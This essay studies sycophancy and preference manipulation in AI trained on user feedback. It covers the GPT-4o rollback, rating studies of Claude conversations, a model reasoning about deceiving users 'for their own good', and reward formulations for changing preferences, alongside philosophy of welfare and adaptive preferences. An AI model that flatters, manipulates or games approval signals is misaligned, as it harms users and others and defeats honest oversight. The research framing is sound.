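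This update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But in its early assessment, the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI believes the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed.

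Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The test group seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, although none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

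The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then relied on users' ratings and preferences to check the result. If training makes a model better at winning approval than at helping people, this will look like an improvement on a test that measures approval. A care company would make the same mistake if it trained its robots on the Sunday answers and then used those answers to choose the best robot.

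User feedback also helped to reveal the problem. OpenAI monitored early use and other signals, including what users told it, over the weekend after the launch, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. So the case doesn't justify ignoring users. People can notice flattery and object to it, especially when many of them encounter it at once and can compare the model with the previous week's version. The client has no earlier robot to compare hers with, and a slow change would be harder to notice.

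In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should help with advice that people enjoy today and regret next month. But as the client's year of lectures showed, a system also has more to gain from changing people's standards when satisfaction is measured over a longer period. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure only if people can still judge what has happened to them.

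### Good ratings for bad conversations

The GPT-4o case shows that users can approve of a flattering model, but it doesn't show whether they still approve when a conversation has harmed them. Sharma and colleagues compared ratings with other signs of harm in the sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and in more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated over roughly the preceding year.

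The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would give the user false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or important personal decisions. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each type of risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. In the larger sample, about one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs. These risks usually came from the assistant agreeing with what the user already believed, and rarely from invented facts. For example, the assistant might agree that a technical glitch was proof of a plot against the user.

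For all three types of risk, rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average for all rated conversations. Users may simply like direct answers or want somebody else to decide. Deferring to an adviser isn't always harmful, and a conversation that carries a risk may turn out well.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that the risk had become real. Ratings stayed above average where users had apparently adopted false beliefs. But they were well below average where users had acted on the assistant's advice or judgements in ways that conflicted with their own values. Many of these users had expressed regret, for example about sending a message that the assistant wrote.

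The difference matters because a rating can warn of harm only if the user recognises the harm. Somebody who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but somebody who now believes in a conspiracy may be grateful to the assistant for telling them about it. Similarly, the robot's client enters a 7 if she finds out about the tablets, but if the robot convinces her that she is just clumsy, she may thank it for its patience.

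Training on such ratings could therefore reduce the harms that people notice while encouraging some that they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users give a thumbs-up to 80% of ordinary conversations, 40% of conversations that end in regret, and 90% of conversations that leave them with a false belief they welcome. A system trained only to raise its rating would learn to avoid causing regret, but also to prefer encouraging the false belief over having an ordinary conversation.

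The way the researchers identified these cases may exaggerate the difference. They often identified unwanted actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give low ratings. Similarly, the signs of false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which are close to praise. People who privately doubted the assistant, or who regretted their actions without saying so, would be missing from both groups. The comparison shows that ratings reflect the harm users recognise, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often ratings miss harm.

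The comparison of ratings has other limits. Users choose whether to rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply. The researchers studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't check what happened to the user afterwards. More than 95% of Opus's grades fell within one level of a human grader's, but that figure counts a confusion between "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, and this comparison depends on the boundary between those two levels.

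In the rated conversations, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The data don't establish that training on user approval caused the increase. New models came out during this period, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, and different people may have started leaving ratings.

### From ratings to a preference model

Developers can use a preference model instead of training directly on thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested one that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies, such as requests to confirm a doubtful belief. They generated 32 replies to each prompt with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used best-of-n selection to see which ones the preference model scored highest.

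Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model sometimes chose a disempowering reply over a better one, but it didn't consistently favour such replies, though users' ratings gave reason to fear it would. So a developer can build a training signal that doesn't reproduce users' apparent liking for these replies. But training on this signal probably won't fix a model that already gives too many of them.

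The prompts were artificial, and the language model that graded the replies sometimes gave different grades to nearly identical ones, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction. The test also covered only one company's preference model, and a developer who gives more weight to raw user ratings could get a worse result.

### When someone else is harmed

In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the person who gave the rating was often also the person at risk. But an assistant that flatters its user can also harm other people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people ask AI for advice about their conflicts with others.

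The researchers first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did, so if humans approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. They did this even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people were less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict after a single conversation with a sycophantic AI. According to the 2025 preprint of the study, sycophantic AI also increased people's trust in it. A developer who measured trust would therefore have seen an improvement, even though the friend or partner on the other side of the conflict would have been less likely to get an apology.

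The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, and some may have apologised later anyway. It can also be right not to apologise, for example if the other person was at fault. But the AI's flattering manner made people less willing on average, and flattery is no evidence about who was to blame. The study is also important because it looked at people in general, while earlier research had mostly shown dangers for people already prone to delusion or manipulation.

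Even a user who judged their own interests perfectly could give the assistant a good rating, because the harm falls on the friend who never gets an apology, and that friend doesn't rate the assistant. The care company would have the same problem if its robot kept the client happy by blaming her daughter for every mistake, because the daughter isn't asked anything on the Sunday screen.

### Intent and lasting change

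The experiments and the product data support the claim that feedback can reward misleading or flattering output. It is much less clear whether any system in use has deliberately tried to change what people want over months or years to get higher ratings from them.

Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intent by letting a model from the therapy experiment reason privately before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often considered manipulating or deceiving users for their own good. It rarely expressed openly harmful motives. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about the model's intentions. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produces its reply, and they hadn't used such reasoning during training. They suspect that the model had learned to make excuses for whatever training had rewarded.

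Williams and colleagues also ran exploratory experiments with conversations of up to ten steps, where a system has more opportunity to benefit from changing the user. Harmful behaviour didn't clearly increase compared with conversations of one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect longer strategies to become more effective as methods improve. This result is therefore only weak evidence that the incentive is absent, but the study also doesn't demonstrate the long-term influence that the theory predicts.

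The product data can't settle the question either. Many people already like flattery, so it can raise GPT-4o's ratings without changing what anyone wants. When a user adopts a conspiracy theory, their beliefs change, but one conversation doesn't show whether their standards for judging harm also changed, or whether the assistant later received better ratings because they did.

To detect lasting preference tampering, researchers would need to follow the same people for months and compare them with similar people who used a different system or none. They would also need to establish whether any changes in these people's preferences raised the system's reward, and whether training had reinforced the behaviour that caused the changes. A company that keeps its users' ratings and its training records could do much of this, but outside researchers seldom have access to either.

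## If someone has been led to feel content, have they still been harmed?

Suppose researchers did follow the care robot's client for a year and showed that its lectures had changed her standards. They would still have to decide whether the rough lifting goes on harming her. She has bruises on both arms, she no longer minds them, and she says she is happy. The argument that the lifting still harms her has three premises:

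1. The rough lifting sets back her interests.
2. The lectures changed only her judgement of the lifting.
3. Changing someone's judgement of a setback doesn't undo the setback.

If all three premises are true, the lifting harms her whatever she enters on Sunday. This kind of argument is hard to resist in some cases. For example, a man who believes a false all-clear from his doctor still has a tumour, however relieved he feels. But bruises, loneliness and a narrow life may differ from tumours, because how bad they are for someone may depend partly on how she feels about them. Anyone who adopts the constitutive reading of her answers will reject the third premise, while anyone who treats her answers as evidence needs a theory of what they are evidence of.

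### What her interests consist in

Philosophers use "welfare" or "well-being" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of welfare into three standard kinds: hedonist, desire and objective list theories. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) points out that hedonism is about feelings and desire theories are about wants, which leaves room for a fourth kind of theory, about judgements.

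Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so their verdict on the client depends on how the lectures changed her feelings. If her arms hurt as much as ever and she has only stopped thinking of this as harm, hedonists can accept all three premises. If the lectures also took away her dread of being lifted, they changed more than her judgement, so the second premise is false and part of the harm has gone. Hedonists reject the first premise for losses that never affect her feelings. On their view, the wrong electricity tariff harms her only if the money would have bought her some pleasure or spared her some pain.

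Desire theorists hold that welfare consists in getting what you want, whether or not you know you have got it. If the client wants careful handling and the robot has tricked her into believing she gets it, her desire is unfulfilled and all three premises are true. But if the lectures have stopped her wanting careful handling, they have changed her interests as well as her judgement, and the second premise is false. On the simplest desire theory, then, she is still harmed if the robot hides its rough handling, but not if it stops her wanting careful handling. This is odd, since most people would think it worse to change what she wants than to hide a fact from her.

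In response to similar problems, some desire theorists count all the desires in a person's life instead of only her present ones. Derek Parfit objected by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for itself every morning. Someone with a free and endless supply would satisfy thousands of extra desires, but would have no good reason to start taking it. Another version of the theory gives priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. This helps if the client still wants above all to live with dignity, but the robot might change that desire too.

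Another version is based on what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts. It can handle the case of a monk who has lived in a monastery since childhood and chooses to stay because he doesn't know what life outside is like. It is less helpful with John Rawls's case of a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants only to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would be the best life for her. They would presumably agree that a fully informed client who doesn't mind bruises loses little by having them.

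On a life-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she judges that it does, so her welfare consists in her judgement and the third premise is false. *The Elements of Well-Being* contains the standard warning that people can feel satisfied while being wrong about almost everything except that they feel satisfied. Defenders of the theory must either accept that the lectures made the client better off or add conditions about where her satisfaction came from.

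Objective list theorists accept the argument most readily. They hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people apart from any pleasure they bring or desires they satisfy. If bodily health is on the list, bruises set back the client's interests whatever she thinks of them. Her contentment may still be good for her, because pleasure can be on the list too.

These theories are often criticized as elitist because they imply that things people neither want nor enjoy can be good for them. Some philosophers therefore propose a hybrid, in which the items on the list benefit a person only if she enjoys or wants them. But the original problem then returns, because if the robot persuades the client to stop caring about her garden, the garden no longer benefits her, and she loses nothing when the robot stops taking her there. Designers who find the pure list too elitist can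 instead hold that the bruises are bad for her and still leave the decision about the robot to her, since a theory of welfare doesn't by itself justify interference.

### Compared with what?

A theory of welfare describes how well a life is going, and a theory of harm has to say which changes in welfare count. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, sets out the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off without it. To apply it, we compare her actual welfare with her welfare in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur, which means the one that otherwise differs least from ours:

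harm of event e = welfare in the closest world without e − actual welfare

On counterfactual accounts, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and benefits them if it leaves them better off. Adam Wingårdh calls accounts of this type dominant in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (LSE, 2026).

The robot lifts the client roughly and has lectured her, and either might harm her. The scores below for a year of her life are invented. The objective list contains health and an accurate understanding of one's own life, but not pleasure.

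| Her year | Hedonist score | Objective list score |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle lifting | 10 | 10 |
| Rough lifting without lectures | 4 | 5 |
| Rough lifting with lectures | 8 | 4 |

The last row shows what happened. Without the rough lifting she would have had a 10, so the lifting lowers her score by 2 points on the hedonist's scale and by 6 on the objective list. To assess the lectures, we compare the last row with the middle one. The hedonist concludes that the lectures raised her score by 4 points, and the objective list theorist that they lowered it by 1. Both columns use the same formula, so we can't use it to decide whether the lectures harmed her.

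This comparison assumes that the lifting would have stayed rough without the lectures. But if she had still minded, she might have complained, and the company might have repaired the robot after a month. Her year would then have averaged 9.5 on the hedonist's scores, with one month at 4 and eleven at 10. Compared with that, the lectures left her 1.5 points worse off, even though they made her happier than the same bruises would have without them. Contentment can therefore harm someone on any of the four theories if it stops her from getting something better. This reply to the robot's defenders works only where a complaint would have achieved something, so it doesn't apply to the incurable pains of old age.

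The counterfactual account has trouble with omissions and back-up causes. A neighbour who doesn't buy the client a better armchair leaves her worse off than if he had, but few people would say he has harmed her. And if her daughter would have given her the same lectures had the robot kept quiet, the account implies that the robot's lectures did no harm, because she would have been no better off without them. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that both problems have the same source. People rely on unstated views about well-being when they judge harm, and the account leaves those views out because it is supposed to be neutral between theories of welfare, a neutrality she calls illusory.

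*A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) distinguishes comparative accounts, which define harm as being worse off, from non-comparative ones, which define it as being badly off. It defends comparing a person with how they were before, a baseline most philosophers have dismissed. That comparison suits the client, who had no bruises until the robot arrived. It is less useful for a woman who has always been poor and has never complained. Her life hasn't got worse, and nobody can say exactly how it would otherwise have gone, but she may still be badly off.

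### Happiness that rests on false beliefs

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give its users whatever experiences they value most, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their lives, and they would never realise that they were connected to it. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because we want to do certain things, not only to experience doing them. Desire theorists can explain this simply, since a user who wants to write a novel never actually writes one.

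Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, doubts that we can learn so much from people's refusal to enter an experience machine. They may refuse because they imagine power cuts or sadistic operators, and a world where nothing could go wrong would be so unlike ours that our choices there might be a poor guide to how to live here. He suggests considering smaller illusions, such as an evening in virtual reality, where he thinks it would be puritanical to insist that real life is always better.

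Sumner also considers whether a life of illusion might be good for the person who lives it but unworthy of a human being. In that case the machine would show only that welfare isn't everything. He rejects this because people are hurt and angry when they discover that their achievements, or other people's feelings for them, were an elaborate deception. The best explanation is that what mattered to them was how things actually were.

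Hedonists can answer that this attachment to reality is useful. People who chase pleasure directly tend to find less of it than people who care about their work and friends for their own sake. So we would expect to find the machine repellent even if pleasure were all that made our lives go well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the hedonist's best reply, and criticises the habit of dismissing hedonism with a quick mention of the machine.

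Nozick's user chooses to enter the tank, whereas the client never chose to have her post censored. Someone might defend a person's right to plug in and still object strongly to connecting her while she sleeps. The machine also leaves the user's desires unchanged. If the operators also changed her desires, so that she wanted only pleasant sensations and didn't care what caused them, a simple desire theorist would have no grounds to object. The experience machine therefore tests whether concealment and false belief are harmful, and we need other cases to test preference tampering.

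In "Death" (1970), Thomas Nagel discussed a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back but who never suffers for it. Nagel thought that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad for us. The opposite view, that betrayal is bad only because discovering it makes us unhappy, does not explain why the discovery makes us unhappy. If Nagel is right, the setback comes before any judgement of it, as the first and third premises require.

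Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, describes a similar case in which a businessman dies believing his family loves him and his firm is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children were nice to him so they could borrow the car, and his partner had been embezzling the firm's money. A hedonist has to say that his life went very well, which Petersen thinks is easier to accept than it looks. In real life such a man would probably find out, and we may be reacting to the misery we expect him to feel. Petersen adds that fewer people would deny that the man's life went well if he had preferred not to know.

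That last condition changes the case a good deal, because a man who prefers not to know has made a decision about his own life, much as the client did when she told the robot not to bother her with medical paperwork. But his decision covers only the kinds of thing he had in mind. He might not want to hear about his wife's affair and still want to know about the embezzlement, if only to protect his children's inheritance.

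### Contentment with the facts in view

A contented slave may have no false beliefs about his situation. He knows that another man owns him and can sell him, and he is satisfied with his life. Critics of hedonism use this example because a hedonist must count the slave's life as equal to a free man's, or better, if his days are pleasant enough. Petersen points out that we may struggle to imagine such a life without adding the fear and humiliation that real slaves suffered. Still, the slave's case is closer to the client's than the businessman's is, because the client can see her bruises and so, like the slave, knows how she is being treated.

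Preferences that people form in response to narrow circumstances are called adaptive preferences. The philosopher Jon Elster compared them to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes. But he dislikes them only because he can't have them, so Elster objected that his dislike can't justify keeping them from him. This objection is about justification, so it holds even if the fox really is happier without grapes. In the same way, if a company's robot has made people indifferent to bruises, the company can't defend rough lifting by citing that indifference.

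The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried that deprived people may adapt to bad circumstances over time and report more well-being than those circumstances warrant (LibreTexts, *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). Surveys in India fit this pattern. According to *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, richer Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although the poor usually fare worse on death rates and life expectancy. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's own reports with diagnostic tests on the same people and found that the reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease.

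These surveys show that people can be ill without reporting it, but they don't show that people had lowered their standards. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so someone who has never seen a doctor may not know they have it. Richer people may report more illness because they get more diagnoses. Missing information and lowered standards produce the same survey answer but need different remedies, since a blood-pressure test will supply the missing information but may do nothing to raise people's standards.

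Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes a case in which the standard itself seems to have changed. Vasanti, an Indian woman, stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot, something to put up with if you depend on a man. She did not yet see it as a violation of her rights. She later left her husband and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police.

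Hedonists can accept that the abuse harmed Vasanti even while she put up with it, because it hurt. Desire theorists can reply that she may have wanted a marriage without violence all along, and resigned herself to the abuse because she believed she couldn't have one. Nussbaum's case is therefore a stronger objection to measuring welfare by people's complaints than to theories that base welfare on feelings or wants. It would count against those theories too if Vasanti had come to want the violence, or had stopped suffering from it.

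John Stuart Mill, himself a hedonist, distinguished contentment from happiness, which involves using one's higher faculties. *Capability, Happiness and Adaptation in Sen and J. S. Mill* (2006) draws attention to this distinction, which offers another way to treat such cases. Someone who has adapted to a narrow life may be content without being happy. But whoever uses the distinction has to decide which faculties are higher, and the person concerned may disagree.

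### Sumner's conditions

In his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness and Ethics*, Sumner tried to base welfare on people's own judgements of their lives without counting the deceived businessman or the contented slave as faring well. He held that welfare is authentic happiness, meaning that a person's satisfaction with her life counts only if it is informed and autonomous. Petersen quotes passages from the book that explain both conditions.

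Her satisfaction is informed if no further information would change her evaluation of her life. This condition covers only the parts of her life that clearly matter to her. If the businessman learns the truth, Sumner leaves it to him to decide whether his life was a farce or great anyway. By this test, the client's answer about her fall isn't authoritative, because the pharmacy's letter would have changed it.

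A person's satisfaction is autonomous if it doesn't result from influences such as coercion, indoctrination or exploitation. Sumner thinks this explains why we hesitate to accept the reported satisfaction of a hopeless beggar or a dominated housewife. They may know all the facts, but they have never had the chance to form values of their own.

Petersen objects that the first condition gives the wrong result for suffering. Suppose a stranger points a gun at your head, counts to ten and walks away. You are terrified, but the gun is a toy, and you wouldn't be afraid if you knew that. Since your fear rests on a false belief, Sumner's condition seems to imply that you have no negative welfare while the stranger is counting, which is very hard to believe.

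One solution is to count suffering whatever caused it, but to count contentment only if the person would still feel it after learning the truth. A harm criterion based on this rule would take complaints at face value and check what caused reported satisfaction. It would still fail for some complaints, such as a score of 6 from a client who isn't suffering and wants her human carer back, but those aren't cases of suffering based on a false belief.

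A deeper problem with the autonomy condition is that it depends on an account of autonomy, and choosing one is most of the difficulty. Petersen notes that Sumner doesn't say which account is best, though he expects the implications for welfare to be clear once someone has worked one out. The robot's lectures and a physiotherapist's advice both changed what the client counts as an injury. To say that only the lectures made her less autonomous, we need a reason to classify them as indoctrination.

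To judge whether the client's satisfaction is autonomous, we could ask whether she would still accept her new standard after learning how she acquired it. This catches some manipulation, but a thorough enough influence would also make her approve of how she was influenced. We could ask whether she had real alternatives when she formed the standard, but nobody chooses their first language, parents or schooling, so a strict version of this test would disqualify nearly everyone's values. Or we could ask whether the new standard is a good one, but then we would be using an objective list after all. People who disagree about which influences are acceptable will therefore disagree about whether her satisfaction is autonomous, and so about whether she is well off.

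The conditions also apply only to people who can meet them. On Petersen's reading, small children and animals have welfare as long as they can enjoy things and suffer, even if they aren't informed or autonomous. Suppose the client develops dementia and can no longer follow an explanation of her tablets. If that puts her in the same position as a small child, anything that keeps her calm improves her welfare, including a lie that wouldn't have improved it before her dementia. Some carers of people with dementia may welcome that conclusion, but it removes a safeguard when the client is easiest to deceive.

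Even if we all agreed that a person's satisfaction wasn't autonomous, that would show only that her own verdict doesn't settle whether she is badly off. A contented slave's report can be worthless as evidence, but to conclude that his situation harms him, we need something else, such as a frustrated desire that he still has or an account of well-being that counts freedom as a good.

### Who gets to discount whom

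People who say they are content have often been told that they aren't. Khader argues in *Adaptive preferences* that defining adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy is especially risky, because it encourages people to discount what the deprived say about their own lives. If a development worker decides that a poor woman's values aren't her own, he has an excuse to ignore everything she tells him. Khader suggests that we could instead define such preferences in terms of a conception of well-being that allows for cultural differences. The worker would then have to say which of the woman's preferences is bad for her and why, and she could argue back.

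Elizabeth Barnes made a related objection in *Disability and Adaptive Preference* (2009). Many disabled people say that their lives go well and that they don't wish to be otherwise, but others sometimes dismiss this as adaptation to misfortune. Barnes replied that this dismissal needs independent grounds for thinking that disability is a misfortune, which is what disabled people dispute. Their experience ought to count for more than the guesses of people who have never lived with a disability and may be imagining only the first week of it.

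Adapting to what is possible can also be sensible. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own endorsement distinguishes these from the rest. A client who can no longer walk to the sea, and who comes to love the view from her window, hasn't deceived herself, and it would not be kind to revive her longing for the beach. Bruckner's test works well for her because she adjusted her own wishes to a limit that nobody imposed. It is less reliable if somebody else has also influenced her endorsement.

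Dale Dorsey, in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), accepted that some adaptive preferences are a problem but denied that they are a problem because they are adaptive. Almost everyone's tastes have adapted to where they grew up, usually without harm. And a robot could give its client a destructive desire unrelated to her circumstances, such as a passion for gambling. If Dorsey is right, showing that the client's standard has adapted to rough lifting is not enough. We still have to explain what is wrong with the standard, for instance that it hurts her or conflicts with things she cares about more.

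Breakey, a philosopher who examines the charges of Elster, Sen and Nussbaum, observes that few people want to disregard adaptive preferences completely. There are options between deferring to a contented person's report and ignoring it. A visitor who sees the bruises can ask the client about them, tell her that other clients don't have any, and offer her a different robot. If she refuses, the visitor has learned something about what she wants, though perhaps not enough to rule out the lectures as the reason she refused.

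### Manipulation as a harm in itself

Someone who can't prove that the lifting still harms the client might instead claim that the manipulation harms her. Manipulation could harm her even if it improved her life. Suppose she spends money she can't spare on online bingo, and her daughter secretly fills her news feed with invented scandals about bingo companies. After a month she loses interest, sleeps better and can afford to heat her bedroom, so the deception has probably left her better off.

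Some objective list theorists count running one's own life in an informed and reflective way as a good, so they can say that the daughter's deception harmed her mother in one respect. Desire theorists can often agree, since most people want to make up their own minds. Sumner quotes James Griffin, who would refuse a personal despot even if the despot could give him a more agreeable inner life. But Griffin adds that he would refuse only as long as the despot's record wasn't much better than his own. For hedonists, the deception harms the mother only if it leads to suffering, for example when she finds out.

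The basic counterfactual account is awkward here. *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) acknowledges critics' complaint that the account makes it hard to see how anyone could harm a person while benefiting her. A natural reply is to compare one part of her welfare at a time. The mother would then have less control over her own opinions and more money, and we could count the loss of control as a harm without denying that she is better off overall.

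Rabenberg's *Harm* discusses Seana Shiffrin's non-comparative view that harm is a condition at odds with a person's will, or so foreign to her that there is "a severe gulf between it and one's will". This fits someone who knows that others are controlling her and hates it. Successful manipulation is a harder case because it brings the person's will into line with her condition, as when the client no longer objects to the bruises. Shiffrin's view still covers the client if a condition can be foreign to her will without her noticing, but then we have to identify her real will by some means other than asking her.

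It may be simpler to say that manipulation is a wrong, whether or not it is a harm. A cleaner who reads a client's diary and puts it back has wronged the client, even if it never affects the client's life. The robot and the daughter may have wronged the mother in a similar way by secretly changing her mind. Welfarists, who hold that nothing matters morally except welfare, can object to the manipulation only if it makes somebody's life worse, and in the bingo case it may not.

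Treating manipulation as a wrong also requires distinguishing it from acceptable persuasion. This is easier than developing a complete theory of autonomy, because people who disagree about the daughter can still agree that threats, hidden sedatives and lies about tablets are unacceptable. But a harm criterion that counts only losses of welfare would miss a wrong that leaves its victim no worse off, so designers would need a separate rule against such wrongs. That rule wouldn't settle whether the bruises count as harm. A second client might have the same bruises and have made her peace with them without any lectures. Only the first client was manipulated, but if the lifting harms one of them because it damages her arms, it harms the other for the same reason.

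## Would it help to ask the person at another time, or as they would have been?

The robot has already spent a week with the client by the time she answers the Sunday question. The company could instead rely, for example, on her judgement from before the robot arrived, or on the judgement she would make if she knew everything relevant.

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues introduce the problem through the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Some time later, she tells it to forget all that and help her order fast food. A friend in the assistant's position might refuse on the first evening but give in after a month, and neither choice would be obviously wrong.

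They then suppose that the assistant's training rewarded Alice's future satisfaction, and that it learned that soothing her worries satisfied her more than encouraging healthy habits. Alice now eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. She approves of what the assistant did, though her earlier self would have been horrified. Her order for fast food could be word for word the same whether she changed her own mind or the assistant changed it.

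Most of the candidate evaluators can be written as the sum from the dynamic-reward model, U = Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), and differ only in which cognitive state θ the designer uses for each term.

### The person before the system acted

The designer could use the person's initial state, θ₀, for every term. If the reward ignores later changes in what she thinks, the system seems to have no reason to cause them. This works for the lectures about bruises, because the year with the lectures scores slightly worse than the year without them by the client's original standard. It also works for the soothed Alice, whose assistant would keep encouraging her to eat well.

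But people also change their minds for good reasons, and this objective gives a system an incentive to stop them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, a term they adapt from debates about whether advanced AI could fix the values of whole societies. In one of their examples, a person and a robot make soup together in a cooking game. The person starts out caring only about delivering plates, but doing a task makes him like it more. If he ever puts an onion in a pot, he will care about onions and plates equally. A robot that serves his initial preferences therefore has an incentive to block his way to the pot, even when adding the onion would raise their score.

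When the care robot arrives, its client might think that wheelchairs are humiliating. One trip to the sea in a wheelchair could change her mind. But if the robot is judged by her original standard, every later outing counts as another humiliation, so it would do best to talk her out of the first one. Asking her again each year may not solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person whom a system has kept in one state of mind may say that she wants to stay in it.

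The starting point may also be bad. In another of their examples, a man begins using a therapy chatbot while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that serves his initial judgement would encourage those patterns, even if he would soon have come to question them.

Serving someone's initial preferences can even give a system a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. The best policy by his initial judgement is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although he would hate living as a poet and rate his life at −10 per step.

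Someone could defend that policy, since Derek said he wanted poetry more than happiness, and plenty of people would make the same choice. The policy in the next example is harder to defend. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which his original self rates at 0, up from −1. The frightened man rates it at −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target.

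Using an initial judgement also assumes that the person has a settled one. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, over a period of up to two weeks. Among the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, the average participant changed their answer to the same case about 6–20% of the time, depending on the case, with more changes in difficult cases.

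Some participants seemed to have started considering fewer factors, while others' choices seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from tiredness, but that it is hard to tell them apart from people's choices alone. The client probably has steadier views about her own arms than about which stranger should get a kidney. But if a company recorded her standard on a single morning, the record would also reflect her mood that morning.

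### Her judgement at the time, or afterwards

If the designer uses θ_t, the person's state at each step, the result is real-time reward, which favours converting Bob to conspiracy theories and lecturing the client. It gives a better result for Derek, who is left alone because the low ratings he would give as an unhappy poet would count.

The designer could also use the final state, θ_H, for every term, on the grounds that people judge best once they know how things turned out. Someone who hated every week of physiotherapy may be glad of it once she can climb the stairs.

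Hindsight protects people less than real-time reward does, because it ignores the judgements of their earlier selves. Under final reward, converting Bob increases the robot's reward even if there is only one step, whereas under real-time reward it does so only from the third step. If the persuaded client would give the week of lectures a 1 in hindsight instead of a 9, the robot's total for the year falls from 60 to 52.

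The same dispute has arisen over nudges, which are small changes in how an institution presents a choice to steer people. Carroll and colleagues report that the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if people are better off by their own judgement afterwards. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating people into approving of it, so he would require their approval both before and after. Soothing Alice would fail his test, but so might giving a patient a treatment that she dreads and will later be thankful for.

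A company could wait before asking, in the hope that the influence will wear off, but it's unclear how long it would have to wait. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that short conversations steered people's moral judgements in a chosen direction and that the shift persisted for 14 days. It adds that people might not notice such influence. Moral judgements about other people's conduct are different from judgements about one's own injuries, and the finding covers only two weeks. Even so, the client would have to spend at least two weeks without the robot that lifts her out of bed.

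### As she would have become without the system

Another proposal in AI safety is to define people's preferences counterfactually, as the ones they would have had if the AI had not acted on them. The client could then go on changing, but the robot couldn't gain by changing her. Carroll and colleagues call one version of this natural shifts reward. It scores each step as follows:

score for step t = Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

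The designer lists the states of mind the person might have been in by then if the system had done nothing, and averages the harm scores the person would give in each, weighted by how likely each state was. Suppose that, without the robot, the client had a 70% chance of still hating wheelchairs in June and a 30% chance of having come to accept them. If she would give an outing a harm score of 6 in the first case and 0 in the second, the outing scores 4.2.

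This reduces lock-in, but it gives a system no credit for helping someone think better than they would have alone. If the client would never have overcome her fear of falling without the robot's help, the designer still judges her walks in the garden by the standards she would have if she were afraid. This objective also fails to protect Derek. Without the assistant he would have remained an ambitious man who writes nothing, and that man would approve of being pushed into poetry.

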